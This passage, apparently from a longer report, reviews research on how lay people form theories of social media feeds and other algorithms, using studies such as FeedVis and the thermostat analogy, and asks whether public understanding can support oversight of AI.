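# Lay mental models of algorithms and public oversight of AI

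## What the public is asked to judge, and the argument that it can

Lay mental models of algorithms are the ideas that people without technical training have about how automated systems work, such as why a social media feed shows one post and not another, how a chatbot arrives at an answer, or what a screening program looks for in a job application. Psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, have examined where these ideas come from and how good they are. Public oversight of AI is the public's power, as users, complainants or voters, to detect problems with AI systems and get operators to correct them. Lawmakers and educators often connect the two, claiming that a public that understands AI can help keep the companies behind it in check.

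People can mistake the effects of an algorithm for ordinary facts of life. One Facebook user had never seen a certain friend post anything and assumed that the two of them were not very close. Then Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, showed her the friend's posts, which the site's feed had been leaving out. Another participant knew that a friend had had family trouble and wrongly supposed that she had deactivated her account. Both were reasonable guesses about why a friend had gone quiet, and nothing on the screen showed that software was filtering the posts.

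### Algorithms, feeds and models

An algorithm is a coded procedure that turns input data into a desired output by specified calculations, as when software sorts emails by date. Dogruel (2021), in *What is Algorithm Literacy?*, finds this definition too simple for the systems people use online, because those systems run largely on data that users supply, so each click changes the results a little. Such a system therefore changes while people are trying to understand it, partly in response to them.

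A ranking feed uses an algorithm to gather the posts a person might see, score each one and show them in order of score, so that many near the bottom are never seen. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) describes the score on most widely used platforms as a combination of signs of engagement (likes, shares, comments, time spent looking), often reduced for older posts. Suppose a platform gives a comment ten times the weight of a like. A cousin's holiday photo has a 20 per cent chance of a like from some user and a 1 per cent chance of a comment, so it scores 0.20 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.30. A neighbour's furious post about parking has a 5 per cent chance of a like and a 6 per cent chance of a comment, so it scores 0.05 + 10 × 0.06 = 0.65. The parking post ranks first, although nobody at the company chose to promote it. Real feeds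 use far more than two factors. Over a decade ago, Eslami and colleagues put the number in Facebook's feed at close to 100,000.

The percentages in that example come from a machine-learned model, not from a programmer. Such a model is a program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers run the program on past cases (who liked what), compare its guesses with what happened, and repeatedly adjust the parameters to reduce the error. The resulting numbers work, but no one could read a rule off them. According to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), such a model is often a black box even to experts, because its predictions depend on vast numbers of interacting parameters.

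A large language model is a machine-learned model that developers first train on huge quantities of text to predict the next fragment of a passage from what came before. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and answer questions, and companies build chatbots on it. These models can have hundreds of billions of parameters.

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines AI systems broadly enough to cover both feeds and chatbots. The *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) reproduces the definition, under which an AI system infers from its input how to generate "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". A feed generates recommendations, and a chatbot generates content. A program that scores job applications generates something close to a decision, and the applicant may never use the program or know that it exists.

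### What it is to understand one

The idea of a mental model goes back to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and runs them faster than real time, so that a person can see what is coming and act on it. *Reasoning about possibilities* recounts his example of Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of geared shafts and a crank that reproduced the tides although it looked nothing like the earth and the moon. Philip Johnson-Laird and others later arrived separately at a theory of how people understand what they hear and read. In their theory a mental model is iconic, meaning that its structure matches that of the situation as far as possible. A belief about an algorithm may resemble the tide predictor and forecast well whatever the real mechanism (predictive accuracy), or it may match the system's inner workings (structural accuracy),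 and a person can have either kind of accuracy without the other.

The standard account of mental models of machines and software is *Some Observations on Mental Models*, by the cognitive scientist Donald Norman. Norman distinguishes the accurate and complete description that a designer or teacher would give of a system from the mental model that the user actually has. A mental model need not be technically accurate, and usually isn't, but it has to work, and people must be able to "run" it to anticipate what the system will do. The users Norman studied forgot details, confused one device with another, and kept up habits that they themselves called superstitions. For example, people pressed the CLEAR button several times before each new problem on all three types of calculator he studied, though two of the types did not need clearing at all. The habit was wrong as a belief about those two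 types, but it was still sensible because it took little effort and spared people from remembering which calculator was which. A superstition about a system that ranks news or job applicants may do more harm.

A folk theory is an informal explanation, often one that many people share, of how a system works and why. DeVito, Hancock and colleagues (2018), in *The Algorithm and the User*, counted four definitions in use among researchers, one from anthropology, one from cognitive science and two from studies of social media. All four treat folk theories as informal knowledge, but they differ over whether a folk theory must name causes and whether it must be intuitive. Popowski and colleagues point out that folk theories range more widely than mental models and can include beliefs about the motives of the people who built the system, for instance that a platform's goals conflict with those of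 its users. These beliefs may be the more useful part for oversight, because a voter who could not predict where a post will appear might still be right about what the company wants. The voter might also be wrong, since folk theories can rest on limited or misleading knowledge, as Gagrčin, Naab and Grub (2024) caution in *Algorithmic media use and algorithm literacy*, a review of 169 works.

Algorithm awareness means only knowing that an algorithm is at work. Algorithm literacy is much more demanding, and Dogruel divides it into four parts: awareness of algorithms and knowledge of how they work; the ability to judge them critically; the skill to cope with them; and the ability to alter or create them, which Dogruel does not expect most current users to have. The parts build on one another, since people who don't know a filter exists can hardly judge its effects. Coping includes private steps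 that affect only the person's own use, such as private browsing and comparing results from different search engines. It also includes public criticism, such as arguing in forums about a platform's design, and could extend to petitions and demands for regulation.

Facebook's feed illustrates the differences between awareness, folk theories, mental models and literacy. The user who read her friend's silence as distance lacked awareness. Another participant, who had some 900 friends but felt they saw only 30 of them, had awareness and little else, knowing that "there's something going on" but not what. Someone else held a folk theory that people whose posts you ignore drop out of your feed. This participant used it as a mental model to predict that ignoring an acquaintance now would mean seeing less of them later, and then did so on purpose. Full literacy would also have meant checking the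 theory, say by visiting the acquaintance's own page to see what the feed had left out; sorting the feed by date when that served better; forming a view on whether the company ought to filter posts in this way; and, if not, telling somebody who could do something about it. Checking is the hard part because, as Eslami and colleagues observe, the site gave users too little feedback to know whether their theories were right.

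### Three roles and a test

Members of the public deal with AI as users, complainants and voters. Users see a system's output and can change a setting, correct an answer or stop using it. Complainants say a system has wronged them and take the matter to the operator, a regulator, a court or a newspaper. They may not be users themselves, as when a job applicant is rejected by an employer's system. Voters choose the people who write and enforce the rules, often for systems they have never encountered.

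*AI Literacy* (2026) calls taking part in decisions about AI as a citizen "participatory governance", and describes it as the most neglected part of existing literacy frameworks. It includes giving feedback on a system, answering official consultations, organising workers and campaigning for new laws. One example is the consultation on the AI Act, which received over 400 responses from civil society organisations, academic institutions and affected communities. The law applies to some 450 million people, so the respondents were a small part of the public and, judging by that list, a fairly organised one.

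Public participation becomes meaningful oversight when the public can detect a problem, attribute it to the right cause and get it corrected. The user with the silent friend only partly detected the problem. She noticed an absence but attributed it to the friendship, so she saw no reason to raise it with Facebook.

The rejected job applicant is in a worse position, because the refusal could be due to the software, a manager who overruled it, or a strong field of candidates. If the software does mark down some group unfairly, the pattern shows only across hundreds of applications, and each applicant sees one. Voters rarely detect faults themselves. They depend on journalists, researchers and complainants to find and trace them, and they seek corrections through elections, which also decide taxes, schools and everything else. No single person has to do all of this, though, as long as the whole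 arrangement gets faults corrected. A user can notice something odd, a complainant can force an explanation, and voters can insist on a regulator with the power to demand one.

### The argument for literacy as a check

*Recital 20*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of the AI Act, lists democratic control among the purposes of AI literacy. It also says that "affected persons" should be able to understand how decisions taken with the help of AI will affect them. *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives the same rationale. The binding duty is narrower. According to *EU AI Act* (2026), an article from the German learning platform AI Campus, the 2026 amendments require companies that provide or deploy AI to support literacy among their employees and others who act on their behalf, but not to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular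 level. In its negotiating position, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, the European Parliament also called on the Commission and national governments to support literacy in the wider population.

In China, Yan and Hu (2026) make a related case in *精准施策，弥合人工智能素养鸿沟* (roughly, "Targeted measures to close the AI literacy gap"), published in the newspaper *Guangming Daily*. Generative AI had 602 million users in the country by December 2025, 42.8 per cent of the population, and they argue that use has outpaced understanding. They link AI literacy to workers' productivity and to society's ability to spot risks, defend rights and take part in governance. Their case therefore applies even without the competitive elections that the voter's role depends on.

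Academic versions go further into what literate people would do. Gagrčin and colleagues describe citizens who can join the debate over the ethics of algorithms, press for rules that protect their rights, and contest unfair practices in work that platforms manage by algorithm. *Artificial Intelligence Literacy and Sustainable Development* (2026) adds that literate citizens are better equipped to take part in algorithmic audits, that is, organised tests of a system for faults. Set out step by step, the argument has five premises:

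1. People form workable theories of the systems they meet.
2. Those theories are accurate enough for the job, or teaching and better design can make them so.
3. Better understanding changes what people do.
4. What people do makes operators answer for their systems.
5. All this carries over to advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, including those that developers use internally and have not released.

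If all five hold, public literacy is a check on AI. Each is a matter of degree and could hold for one role but not another.

Premise 1 looks the safest, since Norman's standard, "workable", is easy to meet. The section "How people work out theories of the algorithms they use" tests it.

Premise 2 is harder to assess, because what counts as "accurate enough" depends on the purpose. A user who wants to see more of a sister's posts needs to predict reasonably well how the algorithm will respond. A complainant who alleges discrimination needs to identify the cause correctly, or at least accurately enough to prompt an investigation. A voter may need neither, only a fair sense of what is at stake and whom to believe. Someone can therefore think that lay theories of algorithms are very poor and still think that public oversight is possible. "What makes a lay theory accurate enough" discusses the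 standard itself. "Why people overrate what they understand" covers a complication, the illusion of explanatory depth, which is people's tendency to think they understand things better than they can explain them. "What people believe about chatbots" examines the premise for systems that talk back.

Premise 3 can fail in two ways. People may learn exactly how a feed works and keep scrolling. Or they may use what they understand only for themselves, like the participant who ignored an acquaintance to tidy up a feed, which isn't oversight. The evidence is covered in "Whether knowing more changes what people do".

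Premise 4 requires the public's activity to reach someone with the power to act on it. The 2026 paper on sustainable development recasts accountability as "mutual understanding rather than top-down enforcement", which leaves out the possibility that an operator understands the public's objection and does nothing. A second worry is who has to do the work. *What do we know about algorithmic literacy?* (Oeldorf-Hirsch and Neubaum, 2023) proposes that researchers balance the literacy expected of users against developers' responsibility for transparency. A stronger objection is that literacy campaigns hand the work to the people with the least access to the system and the least time to study it. This report tests the premise for users and complainants in "When users find faults and whether anyone has to answer", and for voters in "How much voters need to know", which also considers how accurate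 a voter's picture has to be.

"Whether public understanding can check advanced AI" covers premise 5. The argument up to that premise assumes that people encounter the system directly, as the Facebook user did with her feed, even if she misread what she saw. An unreleased model has no public users, so people outside the company can't see its outputs and depend on what its developers disclose, what insiders report or what the law requires the company to reveal.

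## How people work out theories of the algorithms they use

People have to know, or at least suspect, that an algorithm exists before they can form a theory of it. In the mid-2010s, many Facebook users did not know that software was choosing which posts they saw, while others had worked it out on their own.

### Who noticed the filter

Eslami and colleagues recruited 40 people in and around Champaign, Illinois, who roughly matched the American population in gender, age, race and income. All but one used Facebook every day. The interviewers asked them to imagine that a friend, Sarah, shared a public story with all her friends, and to say whether it would appear in their own feeds. Twenty-five of the 40 thought it would. When they missed a friend's post, they assumed they had scrolled too quickly or visited too rarely. The other 15 knew that Facebook might leave Sarah's story out.

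Twelve of those 15 had compared how much they saw of different friends and noticed that some turned up far more than others. A few had gone to a friend's own page and found posts there that had never reached their feed. Seven had reasoned from the size of their networks: with so many friends posting, Facebook had to leave something out. Only three had heard about the filter from other people or the news. (Some had more than one reason.)

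Participants who knew that Facebook filtered their feed used the site more actively. These 15 opened it about 27 times a day on average, against about seven for the rest, although a few very heavy users raised that average. All 15 posted, while some of the unaware participants only read. The six participants who had never used the feed's settings were all unaware. The seven who ran a Facebook page or group were all aware, because Facebook shows page managers how many people each post reaches, and they guessed that their personal posts were filtered too. Awareness did not vary noticeably with years of membership, number of friends, or the share of friends' posts that appeared in the feed.

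Eslami and colleagues conclude that people learn little from exposure alone and that, without outside information, they need to engage actively to discover that an algorithm is there. The numbers fit that conclusion, but the causation could also run the other way, since someone who already suspects a filter has a reason to look through the settings. The page managers are the most convincing case, because they came across evidence of the algorithm while doing something else. Either way, someone who scrolls passively for ten years may never form a theory, which is a gap in the first premise.

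The researchers then showed all the participants what the feed had left out. Their tool, FeedVis, listed every post by a participant's friends over a week or less beside the posts that Facebook had selected, with the missing ones in white. Another screen sorted friends into "rarely shown", "sometimes shown" and "mostly shown". One woman compared this to waking up in *The Matrix*. When they were allowed to make changes, participants moved 43 per cent of their friends to a different category but only 17 per cent of the posts. Many of the hidden posts were birthday wishes and chat between other people, and by the end 21 of the 40 participants had come to appreciate the filter.

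Two to six months later the researchers emailed the participants, and 30 replied. Of these, 83 per cent said they had changed their behaviour, but the paper also lists nine who reported no change in usage, which is inconsistent unless some people were counted in both groups. Twenty-one had begun trying to steer their feeds. Thirteen used the feed's settings for the first time, mostly to sort posts by date, and ten changed how they dealt with friends, for instance by being choosier about what they liked. Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with the feed as before. One person gave up Facebook because she felt it had lied to her. The study had no control group and relied on self-reports, and the quarter of participants who did not reply may have had the least to report. It is decent evidence that people who learn about a filter start to act on theories of it, but much weaker evidence of how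 many do.

### Ten theories of one feed

Participants explained what they saw as they explored FeedVis. The researchers used these explanations in a second paper, *First I “like” it, then I hide it* (2016), which identifies ten folk theories. Quartz listed the theories, with remarks from the participants, in *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing “folk theories”*.

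| Theory | What its holders believe |
|---|---|
| Personal Engagement | The more you interact with someone, the more of their posts you see. |
| Global Popularity | Posts with many likes and comments reach more people. |
| Format | The type of post matters. One user thought plain text travelled further than photos or video. |
| Narcissus | You see more from people who resemble you, such as members of the same club. |
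| Original Content | Your own photo reaches more people than one you share from another page. |
| Control Panel | Your settings, and the things you have hidden before, shape your feed. |
| Loud and Quiet Friends | Friends who post constantly crowd out those who seldom post. |
| Eye of Providence | Facebook sees everything, and nobody outside can understand it. |
| Fresh Blood | New friends appear more often. |
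| Randomness | Facebook picks a random share of each friend's posts. |

Some of these theories barely describe a mechanism. The Eye of Providence theory expresses awe more than it explains, but the user who held it had some evidence. His feed was full of very liberal posts, so he concluded that Facebook had detected his own politics.

When the researchers asked participants how they would get a particular post to appear, or otherwise control their feeds, people drew on only two of the ten theories, Personal Engagement and Control Panel. Eight of the 40 could think of nothing to try. One of them, asked how to make a cousin's story appear, answered, "If they told me what to do, I would do it!" This matters for the first premise because Norman judges a mental model by whether people can use it. A belief in Fresh Blood or Randomness may satisfy someone's curiosity, but it doesn't give them a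 way to control their feed.

The 2016 paper attributes much of this theorising to "seams", visible hints about what the software is doing, such as the white gaps in FeedVis and the sorting of friends by how often they appear. Most commercial feeds hide seams to make the experience smooth. Users who had seen the seams developed theories quickly and made plans that depended on them. *Embracing Seamfulness and Uncertainty in Designing around Hidden Algorithms* (Eslami and Karahalios, 2019) argues for deliberately building seams into algorithmic systems, so that people engage with an algorithm and gain an overall, if uncertain, understanding of it.

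A hint can also prompt a theory that is merely plausible. FeedVis showed who was in the "mostly shown" column but not why. The participant who proposed the Fresh Blood theory saw a recent friend there and supposed that newness was the reason. FeedVis had at most a week of that friend's posts to work from.

### What people build their theories from

Much of what users believe about feeds concerns who will see their own posts. DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues, in *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (2018), interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25, mostly about Facebook and Instagram. The interviewer wrote down every factor each participant mentioned. Participants then arranged cards showing these factors to represent how they thought the platform distributes posts, and afterwards received extra cards with factors from earlier research.

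Nearly all of them (89 per cent) based their theories on the platform itself. An exchange student from Singapore decided that Instagram ignored location, because friends in the United States got no priority over friends at home. One person had noticed a button for rejecting certain kinds of content and inferred that Facebook must rank posts by content. Another had a theory more about the company than its software, reasoning that Instagram must push celebrities and verified accounts to the top because they bring in revenue.

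Half of the participants combined such observations with information from outside the platform, usually from friends or the press. One woman had suspected since high school that likes and comments affected what she saw, and became convinced when her boyfriend, who had read it on Reddit, told her so. People who relied only on the platform all had above-average internet skills, while those who relied only on others all had below-average skills. But the second group must have contained only about three people, too few to support a general conclusion.

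DeVito and colleagues also classed 60.7 per cent of participants' theories as malleable and 28.6 per cent as rigid, and could not classify the rest. One participant with a malleable theory, who claimed to understand perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of Facebook's feed, tripled the number of factors in their model after seeing the extra cards. Another with a rigid theory rejected every new card and relied on observation. People with rigid theories tended to have developed them by watching the platform and extrapolating, with little input from anyone else. The sample is too small to show whether working alone made people more rigid or whether rigid people were less likely to consult others. It does suggest that the users who sound most like experts may be the ones whose ideas have been challenged least.

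### When the platform changes

Platforms change their ranking constantly, often without notice, so a user's theory of how it works can stop working. DeVito (2021), in *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, opens with an imagined user who has not come out to her family. She adds every relevant tag and keyword to her posts about queer life, believing Facebook will then show them only to people with similar interests. The strategy works for a month, then fails when Facebook changes something.

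For seven weeks in the summer of 2019, DeVito gave weekly tasks to 25 LGBTQ+ adults in the United States, none of them social media professionals. They drew diagrams of how a post reaches its audience, listed every change they could remember from the past four years, and wrote letters to a chief executive. All 25 knew that algorithms were at work, compared with 15 of 40 participants in Champaign. DeVito chose this group because they have more to lose if the wrong people see a post, which gives them a strong reason to pay attention. The difference is therefore weak evidence that awareness had spread among the public between the two studies.

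What varied was how much detail they had, and DeVito distinguishes four levels:

- **Basic awareness:** an algorithm does something, though the person cannot say what. One participant's diagram attributed the process to "internet magic".
- **Causal powers:** the algorithm has a particular effect, such as choosing which posts friends see.
- **Mechanistic fragments:** the person has a list of factors that the system weighs, and reshuffles it as new evidence comes in.
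- **Mechanistic ordering:** the factors form a sequence. One diagram had a post going to the top of the feed if people liked it at a high rate, and otherwise to a niche audience.

Every participant noticed changes, but mostly visible ones, such as a new button or layout. All but three also described at least one change to an algorithm, although in about two thirds of these cases they did not identify it as one. When DeVito asked specifically for algorithmic changes, slightly under half of the answers described changes to features instead. People can thus notice a change but attribute it to the wrong cause, and a complaint based on that mistake will probably be misdirected.

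Participants saw adapting to changes as work, and one limited it to an hour per change. Whether they adapted depended largely on what DeVito calls "platform spirit", a user's sense of what a platform is and what it is for. People generally tried to adapt to changes that seemed to fit that spirit, even if they complained. When a change didn't seem to fit, most used the platform less or left. One participant quit Tumblr, a blogging site, after it banned nudity, because they had seen it as a place to explore sexuality. The same person wanted to quit Facebook too but had too many important connections there.

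A few of the people with more detailed theories stayed on the platform and tried to outwit it. One recruited nine friends for an experiment to find out whether Facebook's different reactions, such as like, love and anger, affected how widely a post spread. This was more rigorous than guessing, but it took ten people to test a theory about a single feature.

### Wider samples and other systems

Interviews with a few dozen people cannot show how common a theory is. French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, asked 3,375 people for metaphors describing Facebook's feed and Twitter. They used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding answers that go together, to group the metaphors into theories in a sample of 1,547, and repeated the analysis with another 1,597. In Germany, interviews with 30 internet users yielded five theories, for example that algorithms serve economic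 interests, respond to personal behaviour or favour what is popular. A survey of 331 people, with quotas to match the population in age, gender and education, found that four of the five were widespread. The fifth, which wrongly attributes a kind of thinking to algorithms, was not. These results suggest that folk theories are not limited to talkative volunteers. Still, agreeing with a statement is easier than coming up with it, so a survey will count some people as having a theory that they first read in the questionnaire.

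Another way to bring out people's theories is to show them what a system has concluded about them. Facebook's advertising settings have included lists of the interests and categories inferred for each user. Of 292 American users who opened these lists in late 2019, only 21 per cent had looked at their interests before, and 13 per cent at their categories. Nearly half thought the categories described them accurately, and over a quarter thought they did not. Some were angry at how much Facebook knew, others were disappointed that it knew so little, and a few, including a white woman whom Facebook had classed as a black man, found the mistakes funny.

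When asked how Facebook had arrived at all this, participants mostly pointed to their own clicks, posts and searches. Only ten used the word "algorithm", and nobody mentioned Instagram or WhatsApp, which the same company owns. This fits the idea that people build theories from their own experience. They best understand the part of a system that responds to them, and may overlook data it gets from other sources.

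Many of the theories in more recent research concern what algorithms do to people, which DeVito calls abstract theories, rather than how algorithms work, which he calls operational theories. In *User Folk Theories of Instagram's Algorithm*, Prenga and Horneber (2025) started from five theories that the Norwegian researchers Ytre-Arne and Moe had proposed: that algorithms are confining, practical, reductive, intangible or exploitative. They interviewed 20 Instagram users and found all five theories and three more: that users can manage their algorithm, that a feed reveals something about its owner, and that algorithms shape opinions and behaviour. People apply the second of these when they read someone else's feed for clues to who that person is.

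Beliefs about motive are especially prominent in politics. Maragh-Lloyd, Stoldt and colleagues (2025), in *They’re trying to influence me to gain the more acceptable viewpoint*, used 29 interviews and a survey of 1,100 people to study how politically engaged users make sense of personalised political content. The remark in the title is an accusation that a regulator could in principle investigate, rather than a claim about signals or weights.

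People also draw on their culture to explain algorithms. The University of Michigan's *Pranav Malhotra publishes new article on urban Indians' beliefs about algorithms* describes interviews with upper-middle-class city dwellers in India. Their social status and their culture's stories about technology partly shaped their ideas about social media. The title of Malhotra's article quotes the phrase "They have my kundli". A kundli is the birth chart an astrologer uses to read a person's character and prospects. The comparison fits algorithmic profiling fairly well, which also draws conclusions about a person from a few data points.

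Cars are a harder test of people's theories, because drivers see at once what the software has done. For *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 American owners of cars that steer and accelerate under the driver's supervision. Most of the owners' theories were about what the car could "see". One driver thought that too many moving things overwhelmed it, another that it needed more input than an empty road in Montana provided, and a third that it avoided only objects that looked like cones. These ideas had practical uses; one man, for example, kept the system off on crowded tourist streets.

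Some drivers also experienced "phantom braking", when a car slows sharply for no visible reason. One suspected the shadows of overpasses, and another wondered if the camera mistook something for a hole in the road, but neither could find out. The drivers had learned from quick feedback where the system failed, but not why. Only one of the 16 was able to share her Tesla's data logs, and she lived in California, where privacy law gives residents a right to their data.

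### Beliefs that nobody checked

Almost all of this research records what people believe without establishing whether they are right. When participants in the 2018 study asked if their ideas were accurate, the interviewers said they did not know. In a 2021 study, DeVito treats real and imagined changes to a platform alike, reasoning that people act on what they perceive. This is a sensible way to study behaviour, but it makes it hard to judge from the findings whether the public could notice a fault in an algorithm. Even FeedVis tested only one belief, that the feed contained everything.

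Eslami and colleagues cite two cases from earlier research in which people acted on a wrong theory of how Facebook chose what to show. Some users blocked friends who were new mothers because they thought these women posted too many baby pictures. The pictures were prominent because they were popular with other users, so those who blocked the mothers were blaming them for an effect of the ranking. Some teenagers added brand names to their posts because they believed that Facebook ranked commercial keywords higher.

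The interviews may also have led participants to form some of the theories that researchers recorded. A researcher who shows someone a chart and asks why it looks that way will usually get an answer, and a participant given a card labelled "location" may add location to a mental model that had not included it. Many participants were students or volunteers with an interest in the subject, so the proportion of the public with no theory at all remains unknown.

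People who know an algorithm is there and want something from it seem to form theories about it readily and use them. To find out how good those theories are, researchers have to ask people to predict what a system will do and then run it, as Popowski and colleagues did with 25 feeds.

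## What makes a lay theory accurate enough

The classic example of a false theory that predicts well is about the home thermostat. In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) interviewed people in Michigan about heating their houses and found two folk theories of how thermostats work.

In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on or off to hold it steady. The furnace has only one speed, so a higher setting makes it run longer but no hotter. In the valve theory, turning the dial further makes more heat come out, as with a tap. Bill, a well-educated man, compared the dial to a car's gas pedal, and when he was cold he might turn it up high to warm the house fast. Heating engineers consider the feedback theory simplified but essentially right and the valve theory wrong. From a few small studies, Kempton estimated that 25 to 50 per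 cent of Americans believed at least part of the valve theory.

### What a false theory gets right

The valve theory of thermostats has poor structural accuracy, but many of its predictions come true. It implies that people should turn the dial up in colder weather, which is good advice in many houses because draughts and uneven heating leave some rooms cold. It also predicts that a high setting will make people comfortable sooner. The air does not reach the normal temperature any faster, but someone who has just come in from the cold still feels cold when it does, so some extra warmth helps. The theory also correctly predicts that lower settings burn less fuel, though the reason is that a cooler house loses less heat through its walls.

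The feedback theory misled some people on that last point. One woman's husband insisted that turning the heating down at night saved nothing, because the furnace had to warm the whole house up in the morning. He understood the thermostat better than Bill did, but he reached a conclusion that wastes fuel because he lacked a theory of how houses lose heat, which Bill could do without.

The valve theory also has drawbacks. It encourages people to keep adjusting the dial, and they waste energy if they forget to turn it back down. In one New Jersey house whose thermostat records Kempton examined, someone changed the setting at least once an hour whenever anyone was awake. Kempton suspected that the family held a valve theory, but he could not interview them, and he acknowledged that they might instead have disagreed about how warm the house should be.

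Suppose Bill rents his house. He understands the thermostat well enough to use his heating, but he could go badly wrong when he complains about it. He might turn the dial from 68 to 85, notice that the air from the vents is no hotter, and report a broken thermostat. The landlord would send an electrician, who would find nothing wrong with the thermostat and leave the real fault, a blocked duct, unrepaired. But as a voter deciding whether the government should urge people to turn their heating down at night, Bill would do better than the husband whose theory is closer to the engineers'.

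How accurate a lay theory must be therefore depends on the person's role. A user needs predictions that hold for the things they normally do. A complainant needs to identify the right cause, but only in enough detail for somebody to fix the problem. For a program that screens job applicants, "it marks down gaps in employment" would be enough, without describing the parameters. A voter needs to be right about the consequences of the available options.

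### Predicting 25 feeds

Popowski and colleagues measured predictive accuracy directly. They built 25 algorithms to rank political posts from X users' home feeds and randomly assigned each of 1,250 Americans to one, about 50 per algorithm. They did not tell participants what their algorithm did.

Participants first studied a feed of six posts that the algorithm ranked very high and six that it ranked very low, and they could choose to see more. They then answered ten practice questions, predicting which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher and learning each time whether they were right. Finally, they answered 30 questions of the same kind without feedback and described the theory they had used. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

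The researchers predicted that people would succeed only if an algorithm met three conditions:

- **Available:** the idea behind the ranking comes readily to mind. One algorithm that failed this condition ranked posts by the share of commas in their punctuation. The rule is simple and exact, but hardly anyone looks at a political feed and thinks of commas.
- **Compact:** the ranking expresses a single idea. One that failed favoured either good or bad writing, depending on whether a post had more than the median number of likes. People can judge writing and they can see likes, but the combination doesn't add up to anything they recognise.
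- **Aligned:** the person and the algorithm apply the idea in the same way. One that failed ranked posts by how caring they were, using a model that was not very good at recognising care in political posts.

Popowski and colleagues use "aligned" to mean only that a person's judgement agrees with the algorithm's. They classed a feed that ranked posts by severe toxicity as aligned because people could recognise toxic posts about as well as the software could. In AI safety, the word usually describes a system that pursues the goals or values people want it to.

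Participants got 85 per cent of answers right for the five algorithms that met all three conditions, and 54 per cent for the other 20. The groups did not overlap, as participants scored 79.6 per cent on the hardest algorithm in the first group and 61.6 per cent on the easiest in the second. Meeting only two of the three conditions did not detectably improve accuracy.

The complexity of the software mattered much less. People predicted the toxicity feed well even though it relied on a deep learning model, but failed to predict the comma feed, which was very simple to program. An algorithm can therefore be easy to predict even when its inner workings are hard to understand, which is encouraging for anyone who wants lay people to be able to follow AI systems.

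The 85 per cent needs some discounting, though, partly because every question paired a post from the top eighth of the ranking with one from the bottom eighth, which left out close calls. The feeds contained only political posts, stayed the same throughout and were not personalised. The researchers also decided for themselves which algorithms met which conditions, and although they had registered the study in advance, a condition such as "comes readily to mind" leaves some room for judgement. Few of the 25 algorithms resembled a ranking that a real platform uses. Popowski and colleagues expect many real feeds to be hard to predict because they combine too many things, which would put accuracy closer to the 54 per cent than the 85. They leave open whether people would do better with a personalised feed that they could sum up as "it picks what I like".

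Two of the researchers also compared each participant's stated theory with the real rule. They report a strong or complete match for 61 per cent of people whose algorithm met all three conditions and under 1 per cent of the rest. Their own counts put the first figure at about half (125 of about 250 people), which is still far higher than the second. People whose theory matched completely got 97.5 per cent of answers right, compared with 55 per cent for people whose theory was completely wrong. So participants had trouble finding the right theory but little trouble applying it.

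Those who did not find it mostly relied on familiar ideas. Among people whose feed ignored engagement, 44 per cent thought that likes, replies or similar signals affected the ranking. Another 19 per cent wrongly included the time of posting, and 17 per cent the post's political leaning. More than 50 people said they had added factors to a theory when practice questions contradicted it. One participant started with the time of posting, then added engagement, then thought the political text might matter too. Such a list is difficult to disprove, because some combination of the factors would probably fit whatever the feed did next. It also predicts very little, because it does not specify the combination.

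### Right answers from wrong theories

About 8 per cent of participants scored 80 per cent or more even though their theory had little or nothing to do with the real rule. One woman ranked the post with fewer words higher and scored 87 per cent, although the algorithm she was given combined likes, retweets and views. Two others, whose feed ranked posts by the number of first-person pronouns, got nearly everything right by ranking posts lower if they were 15, 16 or 17 days old.

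A wrong theory can still predict a feed's ranking correctly when two signals move together. Suppose a feed ranks by likes alone and a user thinks it ranks by retweets. If one post has 900 likes and 200 retweets and another has 40 likes and 10 retweets, both rules put the first post on top. The user predicts the order correctly and sees no reason to doubt the theory. In the experiment's likes feed, ranking by retweets, replies or views would have given the correct answer for every pair of posts.

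Now suppose people share a politician's foolish post to mock it, and it gets 300 likes and 800 retweets. A charity's appeal gets 700 likes and 50 retweets. The user expects the feed to put the politician's post first, but it puts the appeal first. The user's theory was already false, but the error shows only now because likes and retweets no longer rank the posts in the same order. A company can cause the same failure by changing its formula, for instance by penalising retweets because they spread rumours.

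A person who consistently applies a wrong rule will be right whenever it agrees with the real one. In the feed that ranked posts by writing quality, a ranking by absence of toxicity agreed on 85 per cent of pairs. Someone who believed that the feed buried rude posts could therefore score 85 per cent and appear to understand it. They would be wrong on the remaining pairs, which would include polite posts in clumsy English. If the feed were burying posts by people who write in a second language, this user would not know why, and might assume that the posts had been rude.

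A correlation can also make a feed appear to do something it does not. In this collection of posts, sorting by date gave the same answer as putting right-wing posts first on 72 per cent of pairs, and ranking by writing quality matched a preference for left-wing posts on 71 per cent. A user could have accused either feed of political bias and given plenty of examples, although neither rule depended on politics. The user of the second feed would still have noticed something worth investigating, because a writing test that favours one side may be unfair whatever its designers intended. But the user would need to name the writing test in the complaint, since anyone looking for a political setting would find none.

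Overseers also need to anticipate failures. Popowski and colleagues did not test this, but they suggest that detecting errors often requires some knowledge of how a system works internally. In *Human control redressed*, Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could predict failures. Their participants, 119 students in Switzerland, first played 30 rounds of a video game in which they had to land a spacecraft between two flags. They then watched part of each of 20 landings by an AI and 20 by a person, and guessed whether each would succeed. The researchers chose the recordings so that the AI and the person succeeded equally often.

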